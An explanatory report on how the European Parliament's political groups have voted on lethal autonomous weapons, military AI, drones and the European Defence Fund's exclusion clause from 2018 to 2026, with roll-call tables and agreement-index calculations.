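# How the European Parliament's political groups divide over military AI and autonomous weapons

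## The political groups and how their votes are recorded

Voters in the 27 member states of the European Union (EU) directly elect the European Parliament's 720 members (MEPs) every five years. Nearly all MEPs join a political group, an alliance of members from different countries who sit together and usually vote together. In 2018 Parliament called for an international ban on weapons that select and attack targets without human control, and it has addressed military artificial intelligence (AI) several times since. During the same period it has voted on EU defence funding, including the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint defence research and development from 2021 to 2027. Some groups support both the ban and the funding, while others oppose one or the other, for reasons that can have little to do with weapons.

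A lethal autonomous weapon system is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without meaningful human control. A drone that a pilot steers by video link does not qualify, however much software it carries, because the pilot picks the target and fires. A munition that circles over an area, compares what its sensors detect with a stored target profile and dives on a match probably does qualify, but this depends on what counts as meaningful human control. The term refers to the degree of human judgement over selecting and attacking a target that a weapon must allow to be acceptable, and nobody has fixed that degree. On a strict reading, a person must approve each strike, while on a looser one it is enough that a person supervises and can call off the attack, or sets limits in advance on the area, the time and the kind of target. The groups have disputed the definition because the scope of any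 ban depends on it. Much military AI, such as software that sorts satellite images or predicts engine failures, falls outside every version of the definition because it does not attack targets.

### The groups in 2026

The table lists the groups from left to right across the chamber. The seat numbers are for 1 December 2026 and come from Müller (2026), *European Parliament seat projection (December 2026)*. The descriptions are rough.

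| Group | Seats | General approach to defence and EU powers |
|---|---|---|
| The Left | 45 | Opposes EU military programmes and favours disarmament |
| Greens/European Free Alliance (Greens/EFA) | 53 | Wants a more integrated EU, defence included, with strict arms control |
| Socialists and Democrats (S&D) | 135 | Wants a common defence policy tied to peace and international law |
| Renew Europe (Renew) | 78 | Liberals who want the EU to do much more in defence |
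| European People's Party (EPP) | 185 | Centre-right; wants a stronger common defence and arms industry |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) | 84 | Favours strong armies and NATO; wary of new EU powers |
| Patriots for Europe (PfE) | 86 | Wants defence to stay with national governments |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (ESN) | 27 | Rejects EU defence powers and wants a much weaker EU |
| Non-attached members | 27 | No common line |

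An early 2026 vote supports most of this. A resolution on removing barriers to a single EU market for defence goods passed by 393 votes to 169, with 67 abstentions. EUmatrix's *Plenary Voting Analysis*, a vote-by-vote review of that session, lists the EPP, S&D, Renew and Greens/EFA in favour, and The Left, PfE and ESN against. ECR split, with 35 members against and 37 abstaining. All the MEPs of Poland's Law and Justice party opposed the text, while Brothers of Italy abstained. ECR, PfE and ESN all backed two amendments, one proposing voluntary coordination between governments instead of a single market, the other affirming each state's exclusive say over its essential security interests. Both amendments lost by more than 230 votes.

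The S&D Group's *Committee on Security and Defence* describes the aim as "a comprehensive EU defence policy" that upholds peace and the rules-based international order. The group can therefore support building up defence while also supporting restrictions on particular weapons, as can the Greens.

No group comes near the 361 seats needed for a majority of all members. The EPP, S&D and Renew have 398 between them. The groups from The Left to Renew have 311, fifty short, whereas the EPP and the three groups to its right have 382. The EPP can therefore form a majority either with the S&D and Renew or with the groups to its right. By EUmatrix's count, it had been on the winning side in 94% of roll-call votes since the 2024 election. In these votes, Parliament publishes each MEP's choice by name. *The Centre Is Holding* (2026), a Swedish Institute for European Policy Studies (Sieps) analysis of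 5,282 roll-call votes, found that majorities form issue by issue and that the EPP still works mainly with the S&D and Renew, often joined by the Greens.

### Old names and new members

Comparing a 2018 vote with one from 2026 takes care, because several groups have changed their names and some have changed much of their membership.

The Left was GUE/NGL (European United Left/Nordic Green Left) until January 2021, and Renew was ALDE (the Alliance of Liberals and Democrats for Europe) until 2019. The far-right groups are harder to trace. Europe of Nations and Freedom (ENF) gave way in 2019 to Identity and Democracy (ID), and most of ID's parties joined Patriots for Europe after the 2024 election. Kaczynski (2024) calls the Patriots a group that "rebranded and expanded". The expansion matters as much as the new name because it brought in parties from outside ID: Hungary's Fidesz, which had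 sat with the EPP until 2021, Spain's Vox, from ECR, and the Czech party ANO, from Renew. Alternative for Germany, which ID had expelled shortly before the election, became the core of ESN, a separate group since 2024. ID's votes from 2021 therefore correspond to two current groups, the Patriots and ESN.

Other groups kept their names but their membership changed. In 2018 British MEPs still sat in Parliament; the Conservatives made up a large part of ECR, and Labour sat with the S&D. Italy's Five Star Movement then belonged to Europe of Freedom and Direct Democracy (EFDD), which dissolved in 2019, and the party has sat with The Left since 2024. Members can also switch groups within a term. Two Dutch EPP members moved to ECR midway through the session that EUmatrix reviewed. Parliament's size has changed too, from 751 seats to 705 after the United Kingdom left and 720 since 2024, so shares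 of a group are safer to compare than raw counts.

### What Parliament can decide

Parliament's votes on weapons have much less legal force than its votes on money. A resolution, such as one calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, states Parliament's opinion but does not bind governments or the European Commission, the EU's executive. It can put pressure on the governments that negotiate arms treaties, but a group that votes for it does not commit anyone to spend or give up anything.

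The Commission proposes funding laws, and Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, must agree on the same text before it becomes law. MEPs can therefore write a condition into the rules and hold out for it in negotiations. The two institutions also decide the EU's annual budget together, and the long-term budget needs Parliament's consent.

Parliament does not control national armed forces. Each government decides what its army buys and how it fights, and EU foreign and defence policy rests mainly with governments acting unanimously. If Parliament refuses EU money for a weapon, a member state can still build it with its own money. MEPs may therefore vote against a text whose aims they share if they think the subject should be left to national governments.

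The Committee on Security and Defence (SEDE) specialises in these questions. For most of the period it was a subcommittee of the Committee on Foreign Affairs. It held hearings and prepared positions, but the parent committee adopted the reports, which is why older defence reports carry the name of Foreign Affairs. The European Parliament's *Amendment of Annex VI* (2024), a decision of 18 December 2024, made SEDE a full standing committee. Renew Europe's *Liberals and Democrats take control of Security, Defence and democratic integrity* (2024) welcomed the upgrade after "some initial obstructionism", and one of the group's German members, Marie-Agnes Strack-Zimmermann, took the chair. When the committee first met in its new form in January 2025, its exact responsibilities were still under discussion behind the scenes, according to Table.Media's *EU Parliament* (2025). SEDE has always shared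 this work with other committees. The industry committee has a large part in laws that fund arms makers, the budget committee deals with the money, and a report on AI can begin in Legal Affairs.

### From draft to final vote

Some resolutions start as drafts from the political groups. After a commissioner or minister makes a statement in the chamber, MEPs decide under the European Parliament's *Rule 136* whether to close the debate with a resolution. If they do, each group can table its own draft. The groups then negotiate, and those that agree sign a joint motion, a compromise text that replaces their separate drafts. Other groups can keep their own drafts, but Parliament votes on the joint motion first, and if it passes, the remaining drafts normally fall. The signatures on the joint motion show which groups accepted the compromise before the vote.

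Other resolutions, and nearly all laws, come through a committee report. One MEP, the rapporteur, writes the draft. The other groups appoint shadow rapporteurs to negotiate for them, committee members table amendments, and the committee votes on the result. Under the European Parliament's *Rule 56* (2025), members who disagree with the text may declare a minority position in up to 200 words, which the committee attaches to the rapporteur's explanatory statement. Nobody votes on the declaration, so its writers don't need majority support, and it is often the plainest account of their objection. Joint motions have no committee report, so they don't include these declarations.

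Both kinds of text then go to the plenary, the sitting of all MEPs. Under the European Parliament's *Rule 189* (2025), MEPs vote on amendments to a proposed law before voting on the proposal as a whole. Resolutions follow much the same order. A group can ask for a separate vote on one paragraph to try to remove it while keeping the rest. The European Parliament's *Rule 192* (2025) also lets a group request a "split vote" on a paragraph whose parts have distinct meanings, if it does so by the evening before the vote. If a paragraph welcomes investment in military AI and then demands human control over every attack, a split vote lets an MEP support one part and reject the other. MEPs then hold a final vote on the text that remains.

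Only some of these steps leave a record of how each MEP voted. MEPs generally vote by show of hands (European Parliament, *Rule 194*, 2025). In 2014 they decided, by 617 votes to 23, to require a roll call for every final vote on a report, but amendments still needed a request (European Parliament, *EP Rules of Procedure, Rules 166 and 195(3)*, 2014). A group or one-twentieth of all MEPs can make that request. The change partly addressed a problem identified by Carrubba et al. (2004), who found that the groups were keeping most of their legislative votes out of voters' sight. But there may still be no record of how each MEP voted on a disputed paragraph if nobody requests a roll call.

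### Measuring a group's unity

A group's majority position can reflect anything from complete agreement to a near-even split. Political scientists commonly measure how united a group is with the agreement index, which Hix and Noury (2008), in *After Enlargement*, took from their earlier study with Gérard Roland. That study covered more than 11,500 roll calls between 1979 and 2001 and found that the groups had become more united over time, even as their membership grew more diverse.

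To calculate the index for one group in one vote, take the largest of the for, against and abstention counts, subtract half of all the other votes cast, and divide by all votes cast:

Agreement index = (largest count − ½ × all other votes) ÷ all votes cast

If 60 members of a group vote for a text, 12 vote against and 8 abstain, the largest count is 60 and the other votes total 20. Subtracting half of those 20 from 60 gives 50, and dividing 50 by the 80 votes cast gives an index of 0.625. The index would be 1 if all 80 had voted the same way. It reaches 0 only when a group splits evenly between voting for, voting against and abstaining. An even split between for and against, with no abstentions, gives 0.25.

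The index measures how united a group is, but not which way it voted. In an early 2026 vote on EU enlargement, 7 members of ECR voted for, 11 against and 54 abstained, by EUmatrix's count, which also gives a score of exactly 0.625. Nor does the score show which parties within a group disagreed, such as ECR's Polish and Italian parties in the defence-market vote.

### What a roll call can hide

The index excludes absent members, so if only the 30 who support a text turn up from a group of 80, the group scores a perfect 1. The official record, such as the European Parliament's *Minutes* (2025) for 26 November 2025, lists the names of those who voted, arranged by group, so a reader has to work out who is missing. Independent sites do this automatically. HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendments to Parliament's Rules of Procedure implementing the parliamentary reform 'Parliament 2024'* shows 18 MEPs from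 one country voting and 15 not voting. The record does not show why members were absent. Some are ill or in another meeting, and others are avoiding a choice between their group and their party at home.

One-fifth of MEPs, 144 of the 720, can force a secret ballot, which hides how each member voted. Their request overrides a request for a roll call. EUmatrix's *EP vote on simplification Omnibus, Due Diligence* describes how ECR, PfE and ESN used this power together in a vote on corporate sustainability rules, over the objections of the EPP and The Left.

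Identical votes can also have opposite motives. The 169 votes against the defence-market resolution came from The Left, which opposes EU military programmes as such, and from nationalists who want the same powers in national hands. Abstentions are even harder to interpret. An MEP may abstain because a text on autonomous weapons is too weak, because it goes too far, or because they agree with it but think the EU should not adopt it. MEPs can also abstain to register a doubt without helping to defeat the text, since only votes for and against decide whether it passes. Some MEPs explain their motives in speeches, written explanations of vote or minority positions.

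A final vote can hide disagreement over parts of a text. In the session that EUmatrix reviewed, Parliament adopted a resolution on public access to documents by 602 votes to 9, with all eight groups in favour. Before that, it had rejected 14 amendments, with PfE, ECR and ESN on one side each time and the other five groups on the other. The enlargement resolution passed by 385 votes to 147, but its paragraph on dropping the unanimity rule for intermediate steps in accession talks passed by only 301 to 300, with the EPP split 78 to 79. Anyone who looked only at the final vote would have counted the EPP as a supporter and missed that half the group had voted against one of the main ideas in the text.

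## Resolutions on autonomous weapons and military AI, 2018 to 2026

On 12 September 2018 Parliament called for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapon systems by 566 votes to 47, with 73 abstentions. Despite the large majority, the groups disagreed about which weapons the ban should cover and how far the EU should restrict itself if other powers do not. Most of this disagreement came before the vote and is visible in the groups' separate drafts.

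In February 2014, Parliament had already called for a ban on weapons able to strike without human intervention, in a resolution on armed drones that passed by 534 votes to 49, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Heed the European Parliament's Call* (2018). Its July 2018 recommendations for that year's UN General Assembly included a similar demand and passed by 390 votes to 103, with 110 abstentions, according to the campaign's *Parliamentary actions in Europe*.

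The September resolution followed a request from the Greens/EFA group for a debate and a resolution before November 2018, when governments were to decide the next step in their Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. The talks were held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms.

### The Green and EPP drafts

In *Resolutie van het Europees Parlement over autonome wapensystemen*, Bütikofer, Valero and colleagues (2018) asked EU governments, on behalf of the Greens/EFA group, to work for an international ban on weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human intervention. They also wanted to prevent the research, development and production of such weapons, and asked Parliament to keep EU defence money from funding them. They argued mainly that these weapons could speed up fighting and set off an arms race, and that letting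 a machine choose targets raises basic ethical and legal questions.

The EPP's draft, *Motion for a resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (Gahler, Preda and colleagues, 2018), called for a common EU position with "provisions on meaningful human control", a working definition, and legal and ethical training for the people who would operate future systems. It did not call for a ban. It described the problem as potential because fully autonomous lethal weapons did not yet exist.

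Whether autonomous weapons existed depended on the definition. The EPP draft defines a weapon as autonomous if its designers specifically made it able to modify its own logic, disregard its original tasking and change its rules of engagement, all without human interaction. A circling munition that dives on whatever matches its target profile would not qualify, because it follows its programming, even if nobody sees the target before it strikes. It probably would qualify under the Green draft, where the test is whether a person controls the selection and attack of targets. Armies have little use for a weapon that disregards its orders, so a ban built on the EPP's definition would have barely restricted them.

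The EPP draft's standard for human control was also easier to meet. It defined control as meaningful if the operator could change the system's task or break off an attack to comply with the laws of war. By that standard, a person who supervises several weapons and can call them off has meaningful control, even if the weapons pick the targets.

A ban with a broad definition might cover some air defence systems, which have to fire at incoming missiles faster than a person can approve each shot. Gahler and colleagues therefore wrote that systems designed to defend forces and populations against missiles, munitions and aircraft were not lethal autonomous weapons. They added that a human operator should still make any decision to attack an aircraft with people on board.

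In their best-known sentence, they warned that "too many self-imposed restrictions" could make the EU lose its technological edge if other major powers did not accept similar rules. Psaledakis (2018) reported that members made the same point in the chamber and that some feared legislation would slow research on AI for everyday uses. Most speakers still supported the resolution on grounds of human rights and humanitarian law. Bodil Valero, the Greens' security spokesperson, argued that nobody should hand the power over life and death to machines. In the Greens/EFA's *European Parliament to call for a ban on killer robots*, she added that arms manufacturers would always look for profit in new weapons but that these were "a step too far".

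The EPP's warning applies more to some of the Greens' proposals than to others. A treaty would bind every country that joined it, not only the EU, although countries that stayed out could still gain an advantage. Refusing EU money for research would take effect whatever Russia or China did, and is the kind of self-imposed restriction the EPP had in mind.

### What each side won

The joint motion followed the Greens on most main points. According to the official English summary of the European Parliament's *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018), it defined autonomous weapons as those without meaningful human control over "the critical functions of selecting and attacking individual targets". These ranged from missiles capable of selective targeting to learning machines that decide whom, when and where to fight. The motion dropped the EPP's test of a machine that rewrites its own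 instructions, along with the warning about self-imposed restrictions.

The Greens also got the ban they wanted, as a call for international negotiations on a legally binding instrument. This went further than many governments wanted. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots listed their positions that month: Austria wanted to negotiate a binding instrument, but France and Germany had proposed a non-binding political declaration, Ireland thought a treaty premature, and Italy thought existing rules could deal with the concerns. The Dutch government considered good programming before deployment to be enough control. Parliament's text contradicted this by calling for human control over a weapon's critical functions "including during deployment" (quoted in Conn, 2018, *European Parliament Passes Resolution Supporting a Ban on Killer Robots*).

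Some of the supporting material came from the Green side too. Their draft cited open letters from AI researchers and from the founders of robotics companies, which the EPP's did not. The joint text kept both and added a third, in which 240 organisations and 3,089 individuals pledged never to develop such weapons, as CHAI's *European Parliament Passes Resolution on Autonomous Weapons* (2018) noted. (CHAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, is a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley.)

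The EPP's gains were mostly in the resolution's scope. The joint text kept the EPP's statement that no weapon then in use by EU forces was a lethal autonomous weapon, its exemption for defensive systems, and its wording that human involvement and oversight are central to lethal decisions. The text stressed the importance of preventing production, but it dropped the Greens' general aim of preventing research and restricted research only where EU money was involved. In the Greens' newsletter, *Greens/EFA Debriefing*, Peterson (2018) counted the refusal of European Defence Fund money for research and development among the group's successes and described the whole text as "based on our ideas". The drafts largely support that description.

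Under the compromise, missiles capable of selective targeting can be lethal autonomous weapons, but no European weapon is one. This implies that a person already has meaningful control over every such missile in European service, but the groups did not settle how much control counts as meaningful. An EPP member could read the text as a ban on future machines that left existing arsenals alone, while a Green could read it as a test for existing weapons too.

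### The vote of 12 September 2018

Parliament's English and French summaries differ on which groups signed the joint motion. The English one lists the EPP, S&D, ALDE, Greens/EFA, GUE/NGL and EFDD, and the French one, *Résolution sur les systèmes d'armes autonomes* (2018), adds ECR. The English list is probably right, since Agence Europe's *European Parliament defends ban on autonomous weapons systems* names the same six groups. The French summary may list every group that had tabled a draft. Parltrack, an independent site that collects Parliament's records, shows seven separate drafts, which would fit one from each of the six groups and one from ECR. It credits ECR's Charles Tannock with one motion, and he abstained on the joint text.

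The table counts the names in the roll call that the European Parliament (2018) published, with the agreement index worked out for each group.

| Group in 2018 | For | Against | Abstained | Agreement index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUE/NGL | 44 | 0 | 3 | 0.90 |
| Greens/EFA | 50 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| S&D | 174 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| ALDE | 58 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| EPP | 198 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| ECR | 9 | 0 | 61 | 0.81 |
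| EFDD | 17 | 16 | 3 | 0.21 |
| ENF | 13 | 20 | 1 | 0.38 |
| Non-attached | 3 | 10 | 5 | – |

The three GUE/NGL members who abstained, all from Ireland's Sinn Féin, later recorded that they had meant to vote in favour. Such corrections do not change the official result, but counting them, the group was unanimous. Isabelle Thomas, a French member of the S&D, was then the only voting member in the groups from GUE/NGL across to the EPP who did not support the resolution.

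The EPP's 198 votes are surprising, given that its own draft had not asked for a ban. Its members gave up little in practice, because the resolution could not oblige any government to sign a treaty and stated that European forces had no weapons of the kind in question. They may also have preferred a text they had helped write over one drafted without them.

ECR abstained almost as a bloc, including the British Conservatives and Poland's Law and Justice party. None of its members voted against, and four of the nine who voted in favour were Flemish nationalists from the N-VA. The group had its own draft and may not have wanted to oppose human control outright, which would be consistent with the abstentions, but the roll call does not record reasons.

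Further right, members divided by country. EFDD had signed the joint motion but split almost evenly in the vote. Italians elected for the Five Star Movement cast 13 of its 17 votes in favour, and British members elected for the UK Independence Party cast 13 of its 16 votes against. Five Star seems to have been responsible for the signature, since Parltrack credits two motions to one of its members, Dario Tamburrano.

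ENF also divided along national lines. All six Italians and all four Austrians who took part voted in favour, joined by two Poles and a Belgian. The 20 votes against came from 16 French and four Dutch members. The far right thus had no common position on autonomous weapons in 2018. Across EFDD and ENF, 36 members voted against the text calling for a ban and 30 voted for it.

### The 2021 resolution and the AI Act

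Gilles Lebreton, one of the French opponents, soon afterwards became rapporteur for the Legal Affairs Committee's report on how international law applies to civil and military uses of AI. He was by then a member of Identity and Democracy (ID), ENF's successor. Parliament adopted the resulting resolution in January 2021 by 364 votes to 274, with 52 abstentions.

On weapons, the resolution stayed close to the position that Lebreton had voted against. Parliament held that a human exercising meaningful control must always decide to select a target and use lethal force, and it repeated its call for a ban. The text could depart from Lebreton's own position because a rapporteur has to negotiate one that the committee will accept.

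The majority was 90 votes, compared with 519 in 2018. The resolution also dealt with AI in areas such as health care and justice, and members could object to any of it, so the smaller majority does not show that support for human control had collapsed. Some members may also have been unwilling to support a report by an ID rapporteur. In 2019 the other groups had blocked ID's candidates for committee chairs. The totals alone cannot separate these explanations.

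The AI Act, a binding law that Parliament helped to write and approved in March 2024, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The developer of a targeting system for an army therefore has no duties under the Act, although the Act would apply if the company sold the same image-recognition software for civilian use. Parliament's binding limits on autonomous weapons come instead from conditions on defence funding.

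### The drones resolution of January 2026

Parliament returned to new weapons on 22 January 2026, almost four years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. This time the subject was how the EU should adapt to drones, and the rapporteur was Reinis Pozņaks, a Latvian member of ECR. Parliament stated that the spread of cheap precision strikes had permanently changed the battlefield and the EU's defence needs, and pointed to hostile drone flights into member states, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Drones and new systems of warfare*.

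Votes on drones are separate from votes on autonomous weapons, since pilots steer many drones by video link. The two subjects overlap when jamming cuts that link and onboard software completes the attack. Jamming has given drone makers a strong reason to add autonomy, but a member could support more drones, and better defences against them, and still insist on human control over each strike.

The resolution passed by 483 votes to 68, with 76 abstentions.

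| Group in 2026 | For | Against | Abstained | Agreement index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 2 | 34 | 3 | 0.81 |
| Greens/EFA | 35 | 1 | 13 | 0.57 |
| S&D | 102 | 1 | 8 | 0.88 |
| Renew | 63 | 0 | 1 | 0.98 |
| EPP | 170 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| ECR | 62 | 0 | 3 | 0.93 |
| Patriots for Europe | 37 | 15 | 24 | 0.23 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations | 5 | 2 | 19 | 0.60 |
| Non-attached | 7 | 15 | 5 | – |

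The EPP was unanimous, as it had been for the ban. ECR, which sat out the 2018 vote, now supplied the rapporteur and voted almost solidly in favour, while The Left, whose predecessor had backed the ban, cast half the votes against. Neither group had necessarily changed its mind about weapons that choose their own targets. The first resolution was about restricting a weapon and the second about preparing for wars in which drones are everywhere, so a group that favours disarmament has good reason to support the first and oppose the second.

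The Greens were less united. They had initiated the 2018 resolution and voted for it without a single dissenter. In 2026, 35 of them voted in favour, and nearly all of the other 14 abstained. Their index was therefore (35 − 7) ÷ 49, or 0.57. Eight S&D members also abstained, including Alex Agius Saliba of Malta, a neutral country.

The Patriots' score of 0.23 is lower than the 0.25 that a group gets when it splits evenly for and against. HowTheyVote.eu's totals by country explain part of the split. French members cast 62 votes in favour. At most 44 of these came from outside the Patriots, because only 42 French MEPs belong to neither the Patriots nor The Left, and only two members of The Left voted in favour. At least 18 of the 37 Patriots in favour were therefore French, nearly all of them from Marine Le Pen's National Rally. None of the 15 Patriots who voted against was Dutch, because no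 member from the Netherlands did so. Spain's Vox, which has six seats, cannot have opposed the text as a block either, since only two Spanish members voted against.

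## The European Defence Fund and its exclusion of autonomous weapons

In its 2018 resolution, Parliament called for an international ban on autonomous weapons and for the EU not to fund them. It could legislate only on the funding. Its upcoming negotiations with national governments over the rules of the European Defence Fund gave it the chance to do so.

### What the Fund pays for and who decides

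The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021) allows the Fund to support work on new or upgraded defence products, from early research to certification. The Fund does not pay for producing or using weapons. It can cover the full cost of research, but normally no more than 20% of the cost of a prototype and 80% of the cost of testing, with bonuses for involving smaller companies. Most projects need at least three organisations from three different countries. From the prototype stage on, at least two governments must intend to buy the product or use the technology.

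The Commission runs the Fund. Each year it draws up a work programme of topics, invites bids and selects the winners with the help of independent experts. Representatives of national governments vote on both the programme and the awards. The regulation gives Parliament no power to reject a topic or a project.

### The 2018 precedent

The Fund's smaller predecessor, the European Defence Industrial Development Programme, had €500 million for 2019 and 2020. The industry committee approved Parliament's deal with the Council on the programme by 47 votes to 11, with one abstention, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs support Parliament/Council agreement on EDIDP programme* (2018). Agence Europe also reported that Reinhard Bütikofer of the Greens/EFA group tabled amendments for exclusions and further safeguards before the plenary vote. Parliament adopted the compromise without them on 3 July 2018.

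That compromise did not exclude autonomous weapons. Its preamble, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), makes eligibility for funding "subject to developments in international law" for products designed for lethal strikes "without any human control over the engagement decisions". No treaty banned such weapons, so the programme could in principle have paid for them.

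### The fight over ethical checks

The Commission proposed €13 billion for the full Fund. Zdzisław Krasnodębski, a Polish member of ECR, became Parliament's rapporteur. The groups in the industry committee disagreed mainly about when ethical checks should take place. According to Agence Europe's *MEPs ban access to European Defence Fund for companies from third countries*, the EPP, ECR and ALDE wanted checks only before a project started, while the S&D and the Greens also wanted Parliament to be able to block a project after its launch. The first three groups won, and on 21 November 2018 the committee adopted the report by 35 votes to 11, with 14 abstentions. Most S&D members abstained because the report lacked the stronger checks.

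A check before launch covers only what a consortium plans to do. A consortium could win a grant for software that recognises vehicles, then two years later train the software to recognise people. A power to stop the project would allow intervention at that point, but companies could then put their own money into years of work and lose the project to a political vote. In the plenary debate, published as the European Parliament's *Einrichtung des Europäischen Verteidigungsfonds* (2018), Françoise Grossetête of the EPP said that ethical control should be effective but also predictable for investors.

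The S&D was itself divided. Ioan Mircea Paşcu, one of its Romanian members, told the chamber that some opponents wanted to impose conditions on the Fund that would make it unworkable. He said their proposals would let members of non-governmental organisations cancel projects. Bodil Valero of the Greens said the Fund was close to a blank cheque because Parliament had repeatedly opposed using it for lethal autonomous weapons but the Council had not agreed. Krasnodębski denied that the negotiators had overlooked "killer robots", but regretted that the groups had found no common wording on ethics.

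In the plenary, the Greens and S&D proposed a milder version that would have let the Commission reject a project it had already approved (Agence Europe's *European Defence Fund, European Parliament ready for negotiations with Council*), but this failed too. On 12 December Parliament adopted its negotiating position by 337 votes to 178, with 109 abstentions. Parliament's official summary, *European Defence Fund 2021–2027* (2018), lists the main changes without mentioning autonomous weapons. Fabio Massimo Castaldo, a Five Star member of EFDD, had said in the debate that the talks with the governments would be decisive in keeping the Fund's money away from autonomous weapons.

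### The deal and the vote of April 2019

The negotiators reached a partial deal in February 2019, leaving the budget for later. This time the text excluded certain autonomous weapons. On 18 April Parliament voted down a proposal to reject the Fund and then approved the deal by 328 votes to 231, with 19 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *European Defence Fund 2021–2027* (2019).

Compared with December, there were 53 more votes against and 90 fewer abstentions. The official summaries of both votes give only totals, so they do not show which groups changed position. Agence Europe's *European Parliament narrowly adopts Interinstitutional Agreement on European Defence Fund* described the S&D, whose negotiator, Édouard Martin, opposed the text, as particularly divided. The Greens and GUE/NGL together had only about 100 seats, so more than half of the opponents must have come from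 outside those two groups.

### The exclusion clause, element by element

In *The European Defence Fund*, a paper for the campaign organisation Article 36, Turek (2024) calls the regulation the first legally binding international act to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons. The regulation sets a condition on EU funding but does not ban the weapons.

Article 10(6) excludes "actions for the development of lethal autonomous weapons" from funding, where "actions" means projects. The clause probably covers research as well as development, because Article 10 is among the provisions common to both. A company might still argue that it leaves out research, since the regulation elsewhere distinguishes research actions from development actions. Even if the clause covers research, general work on sensors or navigation could qualify for funding if its purpose was not to develop such a weapon.

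The weapon must also be lethal, and the clause covers only "strikes against humans", so it does not apply to a machine that jams radios or destroys drones. The clause leaves unclear whether an attack on a crewed vehicle, such as a tank, is a strike against humans. The 2018 resolution was broader because it covered attacks on "individual targets" of any kind.

The most permissive element of the exclusion is that it covers only weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control". If an operator could control a weapon, its maker can argue that the Fund may pay for it, even if an army later uses it without that control. Parliament's resolution had demanded control during deployment, which depends on how an army uses the weapon. The regulation defines 24 terms but not meaningful human control, so it does not settle the groups' old disagreement about supervision and approval.

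The control in question is over "selection and engagement decisions", meaning the choice of a target and the decision to attack it. Under a strict reading, a weapon is eligible only if a person is able to control both decisions. A looser reading would також allow a weapon if a person can control just one, for instance by choosing the target and leaving the moment of attack to the software.

The exception allows funding for "early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes". It resembles the exemption for defensive systems that the EPP obtained in the 2018 resolution, but the word "countermeasures" could cover more than air defence. For example, a company might describe an automatic gun that protects a base as a countermeasure, even though the gun would fire at people.

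### Three hypothetical projects

The clause excludes a drone that flies to a set area, uses software to identify people as enemy soldiers and dives on them with no means for an operator to intervene. If the designers add a radio link through which an operator can approve or cancel each strike, human control becomes possible and the project may qualify. If the drone also has a second mode that attacks alone when jamming cuts the link, whether the exclusion applies depends on whether assessors look at the drone as a whole or at each way of using it.

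A system that intercepts missiles can get funding even if it chooses its targets and fires by itself, because its targets are not humans and the exception for defensive countermeasures also covers it. Its eligibility is less certain if it can also shoot down crewed aircraft.

Software that recommends targets to an officer is also likely to qualify, because the officer can refuse each recommendation. An officer with ten seconds to approve each of several hundred targets may not exercise much judgement, but the clause requires only that meaningful control be possible. After development, a government could connect the software to a weapon and remove the officer. The EU does not own the products of the development projects it supports, and the exclusion applies only to the Fund's money.

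Under Article 7, companies first assess the ethics of their own proposals. The Commission then screens each proposal with independent experts, orders a fuller assessment where needed and must reject proposals that are ethically unacceptable. ENAAT (2025), a report by a network of groups that campaign against the arms trade, calls the self-assessments "a box-ticking exercise". It also finds it suspicious that no companies were excluded under the EU's general financial rules in the 2021 call for proposals. The lack of exclusions is weak evidence about autonomous weapons, since those rules are separate from the exclusion clause and perhaps no offending company applied. The worry about self-assessment is stronger, because whether a drone is eligible may depend on design details that the applicants know best.

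### Why the Greens claimed the clause and condemned the Fund

Greens/EFA said in *Deal on EU fund a worrying gift to defence industry* that it had secured the exclusion during the final night of negotiations. The claim is plausible because Bütikofer was the group's shadow rapporteur and the Greens had pursued the idea since the smaller 2018 programme, though the other negotiators and the governments had to accept the wording. After the April vote, Bütikofer called the clause the "only glimmer of hope" in the law (Greens/EFA's *European Defence Fund boost for the defence industry with no Parliamentary scrutiny* (2019)).

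This is consistent, because the clause removed one kind of weapon from a programme that the Greens opposed on other grounds. They expected the Fund to increase arms exports to authoritarian governments and to do nothing about wasteful duplication between national industries. Bütikofer also said that it could finance new nuclear weapons. The Fund excludes products that "applicable international law" prohibits, such as chemical weapons. But international law does not prohibit nuclear weapons for every state, and the regulation has no separate clause against them.

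The Greens objected most strongly to Parliament's loss of scrutiny. In December 2018 even Grossetête had wanted the Commission to run the Fund under Parliament's control. The final rules let governments, but not Parliament, vote on the yearly programmes. Bütikofer complained that the negotiators had given up positions that the industry committee had adopted, and called it scandalous that Parliament had refused to supervise more than €13 billion of spending. Parliament can still question the Commission and receives an evaluation of the Fund, which must cover the ethics procedures, but it cannot use either to stop a project.

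The Fund's supporters thought it would reduce waste. European Interest quoted Krasnodębski as saying that joint development would prevent "unnecessary duplication", improve security and create jobs. Grossetête called the vote a victory over "ideological opponents". The Fund's rules partly support the argument about waste, since they require companies to cooperate across borders and governments to show interest in the result. But the rules do not make any government close a competing national project, so the Greens' doubts about duplication were also reasonable.

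### What Parliament voted on in April 2021

The governments cut the Fund's budget before the law came back to Parliament. The Fund received €7.953 billion, about a third of it for research, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament approves Interinstitutional Agreement on European Defence Fund* (2021).

This was a second reading, in which Parliament considers a text that the Council has already adopted. The European Parliament's *Indicative voting list* (2021) notes that there is "no final vote" at this stage. MEPs could reject or amend the text only with a majority of all members (353 of 705). Otherwise it would pass unchanged.

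The Left's proposal to reject the Fund lost by 139 votes to 527, with 31 abstentions (European Parliament, 2021). The Left and the Greens had fewer than 120 seats between them, so at least 20 of the votes for rejection came from other groups or non-attached members. The 527 votes against rejection are the closest measure of support for the Fund, but an imperfect one, because rejection would have ended the procedure and cancelled all amendments. Members who wanted to change the law therefore also had a reason to vote against rejection.

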